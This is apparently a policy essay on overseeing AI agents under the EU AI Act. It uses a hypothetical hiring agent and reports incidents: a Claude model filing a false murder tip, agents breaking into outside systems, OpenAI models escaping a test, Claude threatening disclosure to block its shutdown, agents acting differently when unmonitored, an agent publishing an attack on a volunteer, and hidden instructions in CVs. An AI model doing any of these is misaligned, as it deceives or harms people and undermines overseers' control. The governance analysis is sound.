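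In the other case, a Claude model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website during a test on 18 July. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October. The police then found the tip in their records, marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to investigators, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

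| Case | When it happened | When the developer found it | When the affected organisation was told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's earliest known incident | January | August | By 9 September |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April | 24 July | From 27 July |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| Police tip | 18 July | By 7 October | 7 October |

The Australian government waited 83 days and the Philadelphia police waited 81. Australia's prime minister said it had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). The police called their wait "unacceptable" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and conceded that it should have handled its response better.

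In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. A developer may need some time to confirm what happened, especially when it has billions of runs to review, but a month seems hard to justify. Anthropic began notifying the organisations affected by its first three incidents three days after finding them.

The Australian side lost time too. OpenAI had written to an inbox for tips from the public, and Services Australia didn't see the email for almost 36 hours. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator. A contact on duty at each end would have helped.

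#### Reporting deadlines start when a company knows

The AI Act's 15-day deadline wouldn't have applied to either case, since both happened in tests outside the EU. But OpenAI took about twice that long to report a breach it had already documented, and the 54 days before that wouldn't have counted toward the deadline. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that every reporting duty begins when a company knows about an incident, and that finding out is expensive. A company can therefore avoid triggering a deadline by not searching its records.

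Article 72 partly addresses this by requiring providers to actively collect and analyse data on their systems. But it lets providers decide in their plans how much to search, in proportion to the risk. An authority could make the duty more demanding by asking how rare a fault the provider's review would probably find. A provider that reads 300 runs a month can expect to find a fault that occurs in one run in 100, but would probably miss one that occurs in one run in 1,000.

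### What later review can repair

The firm learns from a review on Monday which applications to reopen and whom to compensate, for instance by paying for a second trip to an interview. It can also change the rules for the next run and keep the log as a test that any new version of the agent has to pass.

When a fault repeats, the largest benefit of review is learning from it. Suppose the firm runs a hiring round every week and the agent wrongly rejects 140 people each time. If somebody reviews each round, the firm can correct the fault after the first 140 wrongful rejections. If the fault emerges only after 12 weeks, about as long as the Australian government waited, the agent will have wrongly rejected 1,680 people.

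Review can also establish who was responsible, but this can get in the way of learning, because employees who expect punishment have a reason to record and explain less. Engineers therefore often hold "blameless" reviews, which look for the causes of an incident rather than for someone to blame. Anthropic followed this approach after incidents that also involved an outside testing company, and treated the fixes as if it alone had been responsible. This works well for repairing a test environment, but an applicant who lost a job is entitled to more, because she needs to know which organisation is accountable. The firm can meet both needs by letting staff speak freely about causes while it accepts responsibility towards the applicants itself.

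None of this helps much if the harm is complete before anyone reads the log. An applicant who took a worse job on Saturday afternoon can't easily leave it on Monday. The false murder tip did little damage only because it ended up among the spam. If detectives had followed it for 81 days, Anthropic's message in October would have come too late to spare them that work. The firm can safely review calendar searches and draft scores later, because it can still correct them before they affect anyone, but it has to check the rejections before they go out.

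## What model providers and other companies can do

Nobody at the recruiter's firm was working on Saturday, but the run used other companies' computers. Unless the firm runs the model itself, every step the agent takes passes through the model provider's servers, and every letter passes through a mail host. Either company could have interrupted the run, though neither had an obvious reason to.

### What only the model's provider can do

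Before anyone builds an agent around a model, its provider can train it to ask when a request is unclear, accept a correction halfway through a task, and stop when told. Agent builders and deployers mostly have to rely on written instructions to get this behaviour.

Training is an uncertain safeguard, though. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave Claude a broad goal and access to a simulated company's email. Claude found messages about a plan to shut it down and threatened to disclose personal information unless the company cancelled the plan. Newer models may well do better, but Gardhouse and colleagues also cite research in which agents behaved differently when they didn't expect monitoring. A provider therefore can't be sure from its own tests that the training worked.

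The provider can also compare activity across its customers. If an attacker hides an instruction on a popular web page and agents at 500 firms read it, each firm sees only one strange run, but the provider can see 500 similar ones and warn all its customers or retrain the model. Some business customers give up this protection because their contracts prohibit the provider from storing their requests.

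The provider can intervene only in coarse ways. It can switch off tools that run on its own servers, such as web search, but it cannot control the firm's mail server. It can suspend an account, but the account often belongs to the agent's builder. If the builder serves 2,000 firms through one account, the provider would have to stop all their agents to halt one hiring run. Withdrawing the model affects even more people, and it may not stop the run if the builder has set up another company's model as a backup. None of these measures ends a program that the agent has already started on the firm's own computers.

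### What the provider can't see

At 17:52 on Friday, the agent's search returned two versions of the job advert, so evidence of the recruiter's problem passed through the provider's servers. But providers monitor for things like fraud and cyberattacks, and opening an old file resembles neither. The provider also doesn't know that the firm has dropped the five-year requirement, whether anyone will check the letters before the mail server releases them, or who will answer a complaint on Monday.

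Gardhouse and colleagues argue that model providers can't fully anticipate risks that arise only when somebody combines the model with particular tools, settings and surroundings. The deployer knows those surroundings but usually has less technical expertise.

It makes more sense for the provider to look for problems that recur across customers, and for the firm to check its own criteria, than to give the provider more information about each customer. To judge the hiring run, the provider would need the firm's personnel policies and probably the applicants' files. That is a lot of private data to share because the provider might notice an outdated advert.

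### What Articles 53 and 55 require

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. Under Article 53, a model's provider must:

- document how it trained and tested the model, and give this to the authorities on request
- give companies that build systems on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties
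- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. Under the Act, systemic risks stem from the capabilities of the most advanced models, have significant effects on the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society, and can spread widely through products built on a model. According to the European Commission, the law presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold, and a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

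Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the computers they run on from cyberattacks. Neither article requires anyone to oversee a particular run.

#### The Code of Practice on agents and loss of control

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet these duties. It is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance another way. By mid-2026, 24 providers had signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta had refused.

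Providers of models with systemic risk that follow the Code must always assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or correct a model

The Code lists factors that can contribute to these risks, including a model's ability to evade human oversight, collusion with other AI systems, and a lack of oversight where people use the model. Providers have to test the model with the tools it is likely to have, so testing its answers to isolated questions is not enough. If they find a risk unacceptable, they must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

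The Code is much vaguer about what those safeguards should be for an agent. It mentions ways of identifying agents, rules for how they communicate and tools for monitoring incidents, but lets the provider decide which are suitable. Gardhouse and colleagues find hardly anything in it on controlling an agent beyond a brief reference to making the model's reasoning visible. The Code doesn't discuss emergency stops or oversight procedures at the level of the model.

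Some of this vagueness is sensible, because a detailed safeguard written for the models of July 2025 might already be useless. Vagueness is harder to justify in rules about stopping agents. A requirement that providers be able to cut off one agent's session without suspending the whole account would stay useful for longer, since it hardly depends on how the model works.

### Has the AI Office used its powers?

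The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules by demanding documents and evaluating models. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

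So far the Commission has mainly requested information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Office also opened a reporting channel for companies that build on these models, where an agent builder can complain if a provider withholds information.

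The Commission took a sharper tone after agents from several companies broke into outside systems. On 11 September, a spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported, relying on Euronews, that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging that the documents they had voluntarily supplied were insufficient.

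Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies as of 6 December and that Bloomberg expected formal investigations to open as early as that month. The Commission doesn't appear to have restricted, withdrawn or recalled any model.

#### Models that are still in testing

It is also unclear whether these powers cover the incidents that prompted the requests. Several happened during tests, and the Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission maintains that providers' duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about an incident in May, when its models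 escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the Act applies to models still in testing, because it regulates products and relies on concepts such as "placing on the market". The Commission's reading fits the purpose of Article 55 better, since assessing loss of control only after release would be too late for some of the worst cases. But a company facing a large fine could make a reasonable argument against that reading in court.

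#### What a withdrawal could achieve

That doubt doesn't apply to the recruiter's agent, which uses a model already on sale. But the Commission's power to withdraw a model from the whole EU market is meant for dangers that a provider can't or won't fix, so the Commission is very unlikely to use it because one firm's agent read an old job advert.

Even then, a provider can reply that it has fixed the problem or moved its customers to another model, as Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out in Soares's article. Pandit suggests that regulators specify which measures they could require, which might include limiting internet access until the provider has solved the safety problem. Such limits look more useful for agents, because they reduce what agents can do without shutting down every product built on the model.

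The AI Office also needs people who can tell whether a fix works. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before its enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). METR, an independent evaluator, has about 30 staff and focuses almost entirely on risks from agents, while the AI Office must also cover weapons, manipulation and the other risks in the Code. Gardhouse and colleagues found that METR pays its technical staff between $200,000 and $340,000 a year, while the AI Office pays at most $109,000 for senior technical roles.

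### The gap between model duties and system duties

Nannini and colleagues explain that when a company builds an agent on another company's model, the law can regulate the model and the system separately, and a different company is often responsible for each.

The provider of the recruiter's model has to assess whether people could lose control of it. Her agent didn't escape anyone's control when it rejected 390 people, because it was carrying out her request. The provider could therefore comply fully with Article 55 and have no duty concerning what the agent did that weekend. From December 2027, the agent's builder would have to design it for human oversight, but only if its intended purpose makes it high-risk. Both sets of rules can apply to the same product while nobody oversees the run.

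The gap may matter most for faults that are small at each firm but widespread. Suppose the model tends to open the older of two similar documents. If 140 applicants at each of 1,000 firms lose a fair chance as a result, the fault affects 140,000 people. Yet it may not count as a systemic risk, because such a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a weaker model could make the same mistake. Gardhouse and colleagues make a similar point about language models that disadvantage job applicants by gender or race. If authorities treat the problem as one of downstream use, they may not scrutinize the model's provider, which could correct it most effectively.

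There is a reasonable case for dividing the duties this way, because a model's provider can't design an approval step for every office in Europe, and product law normally places most of the responsibility on whoever makes the finished product. This year's amendments narrow the gap in supervision by having the AI Office supervise both the model and the system when the same company develops them. That helps with agents such as Claude Code and Codex, but it doesn't create an oversight duty for a system that isn't high-risk.

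The division works badly, however, if the system's builder lacks information about the model or nobody has defined the system's purpose, both of which are common with general-purpose agents.

#### What the critics want

Two of the three people who wrote *Regulating AI Agents* set out their demands in Tech Policy Press. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, ask the AI Office to explain three things:

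- how far a provider's risk assessment must anticipate the agents that others will build on its model
- what adequate protection against loss of control looks like for an agent
- who has to deal with harm that arises only when several agents interact, even though no single output is harmful

The Code acknowledges the risk from interacting agents but doesn't specify whether model providers are responsible for it. Gardhouse and Oueslati also object that only model providers have to address misuse, while agent builders only have to meet general cybersecurity requirements. Builders seem to need the stricter requirements when, for example, a job applicant hides an instruction to the agent in his CV. The provider can train the model to ignore such text, but the builder decides whether an agent that has just read a stranger's document may send emails.

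The European Commission says its definitions of systems and models cover agents, but describes its regulatory considerations as "only preliminary at this stage". It says the AI Office will consider developing strategies for agents if needed, and has included agent evaluation in a call for outside technical help. Firms already leave agents running over weekends, so the Commission is asking them to make long-term decisions before it has settled its own approach to agents.

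### What changes with open-weight models

The provider loses most of its powers if the recruiter's firm downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own server. The provider no longer receives the requests, so it can't monitor them, and it has no account to suspend. It can stop offering the download, but it can't delete copies that others already have. If it finds a fault and releases a better version, nobody has to install it.

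The provider's training still has an effect, because the firm starts with the behaviour the provider gave the model. But anyone with the parameters can train the model further so that it stops refusing or asking. A licence may forbid this, though the provider would have to find the user and go to court to enforce it.

A recall by the AI Office also couldn't switch off an agent that already runs on a private computer. It could still help by making the model harder to find and discouraging law-abiding companies from using it. The Act exempts providers of some open-source models from the documentation duties in Article 53, but not providers of models with systemic risk.

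Other companies keep the powers they had, whichever model the agent uses:

| Who | What they can still do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Stop the server, withdraw the agent's keys, read complete logs | It may have nobody on duty |
| Cloud host | Shut down a rented server | It sees traffic and computing load but usually not the purpose, and has no power over a computer in the firm's own office |
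| Mail host | Hold or block messages | The agent may use another channel |
| Payment firm | Refuse a payment or freeze a card | It can stop only actions that cost money |
| Website | Block an account or limit how fast it acts | It may not recognise the visitor as an agent |

An open-weight model can even make oversight easier for an honest firm. The model changes only when the firm replaces it, so a reviewer can repeat Friday's search with the same version. The logs also stay in one place. The recruiter loses little by not having a provider monitor the model's use, since the provider probably wouldn't have noticed her mistake.

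The loss is much greater when the deployer is the one misusing the agent. A fraudster who runs an agent on a private server has no reason to stop it, and the model's provider can't stop it either. The victims then depend on mail hosts, banks and website operators to intervene, and each of these sees only part of what the agent does.

### How a stranger could find the person behind an agent

In February 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw offered a contribution to a software project. When a volunteer rejected the contribution, the agent wrote and published an article attacking him, as Gardhouse and Oueslati recount. A person in that position needs to know whose agent it is and how to ask for it to be stopped.

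*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by AI governance researcher Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier shows others that an agent is involved and which one it is, and can include details such as the underlying model and the people responsible. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), also by Chan and colleagues, describes shared systems outside the agents, much as websites share the technology that secures a connection. These systems could link an agent to a legal person, certify what it can do, and give people ways to report harm and reverse actions.

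Put together, these ideas could work roughly like this:

1. The software around the agent attaches an identifier to each message and signs it with a cryptographic key, so that others can detect a forgery. The model doesn't do this itself, because it might leave the identifier out.
2. The recipient looks up the identifier in a register, which lists the agent's builder and an address for complaints.
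3. The recipient sends the message to that address and asks for the agent to stop.
4. The company that issued the identifier checks the signature and forwards the request to the deployer. If nobody responds within an hour, the builder pauses the agent.
5. If the recipient wants compensation, a court can order the issuer to name the deployer.

With an identifier, the Philadelphia police could also have learned sooner who sent them the false murder tip, if somebody had looked at the identifier.

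A competitor could abuse the fourth step by sending complaints just to interrupt a firm's work, so a single complaint should probably stop only the agent's actions towards the person complaining. Several complaints, or one with good evidence, could pause the whole run until somebody has checked it.

#### Privacy and openness

An agent that uses the same identifier everywhere can be tracked across websites. If the recruiter's personal agent looks up a medical condition, a divorce lawyer and a new job, the websites could combine their records and work out that one person is behind all three searches. To prevent this, the agent could use a different identifier on each website, with only the issuer able to connect them. But the issuer would then hold a detailed record of people's lives, which both criminals and governments would want.

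Identifiers could also close off parts of the internet. Suppose most large websites accept only agents with an identifier from one of five big companies. A student who builds an agent on an open-weight model would need a potential competitor's permission for it to use those sites, and a shop could block agents that compare its prices with other shops' prices. Chan and colleagues recognise that their measures could threaten privacy and concentrate power.

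Criminals would not label their agents honestly either, so identifiers are most useful for accidents involving legitimate firms, which make up most of the cases here. It seems reasonable to require these firms' agents to carry an identifier when they send messages, make payments or change other people's data, but to let them do ordinary reading anonymously. Several organisations should be able to issue identifiers, so that no company can exclude its rivals.

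None of this is standard practice yet. The Code of Practice describes ways of identifying agents as a possible safeguard but doesn't require them, and most of the 30 products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* don't give websites a stable way to verify them. NIST is working on agent identity, but any resulting standard will be voluntary. Firms have a reason to adopt identifiers inside their own networks, where they need to know which agent changed a file, but less reason to pay for a system that helps outsiders file complaints about them.

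### Who can do what

| Intervention point | Model provider | Agent builder | Deployer | User | Infrastructure company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits before the run | Trains the model and restricts the tools it hosts | Sets default permissions | Issues credentials and decides what the agent may be used for | Writes the request | Offers narrow keys and sending limits |
| Approval | Trains the model to ask | Builds the approval gate and decides what it displays | Decides which actions need approval, and by whom | Accepts or refuses | Asks for confirmation, as banks do for some payments |
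| Monitoring | Looks for patterns across customers | Displays and records the run | Names an overseer | Follows the run | Detects unusual traffic or payments |
| Stopping and undoing | Cuts off the model | Provides a stop for one run | Withdraws credentials and repairs the harm | Presses stop | Holds messages and restores deleted data |
| Later review | Searches its records and retrains the model | Fixes faults in the product | Compensates people and changes its rules | Explains what she wanted | Supplies its own records |
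| Action from outside | Suspends an account or withdraws the model | Disables the agent | Receives complaints | Reports faults | Blocks an account |

The agent is less well supervised than the table suggests because of who holds several of these powers. The companies that run databases and mail servers often decide whether an action can be undone, yet the AI Act treats the makers of an agent's tools as neither model providers nor system providers. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act relies mainly on contracts to involve them. Railway extended its delay on deletions after a customer lost a database, but a company that has had no such incident may keep permanent deletion as the default. A firm should therefore check how to reverse an agent's actions on a service before connecting the agent to it.

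Outside companies are also poorly placed to stop a single run. The model's provider may have to suspend thousands of agents to stop one, and the mail host can block the letters but not the changes to the database. If the agent's builder hosts the agent, it could stop that run alone, but it has no way of knowing that the job advert is out of date.

Nobody is in a position to notice a fault that appears only once or twice at each of many firms and involves models and tools from several companies. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body collect the information companies already report under the Act. This would be a useful start, but it would miss the recruiter's case unless her firm recognised the mistake and had to report it.

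The applicants have no power while the agent is running. Applicant 212 received a rejection at 09:14 on Saturday and might have known at once that something was wrong, because the advert didn't ask for five years' experience. The firm could give him a way to intervene without waiting for a new law or an international register. Each letter could state the main reason for the decision and include a reply address that pauses the remaining rejections until a person has read the message. Some disappointed applicants would use it without good cause, but that would only delay the other rejections from Saturday to Monday.
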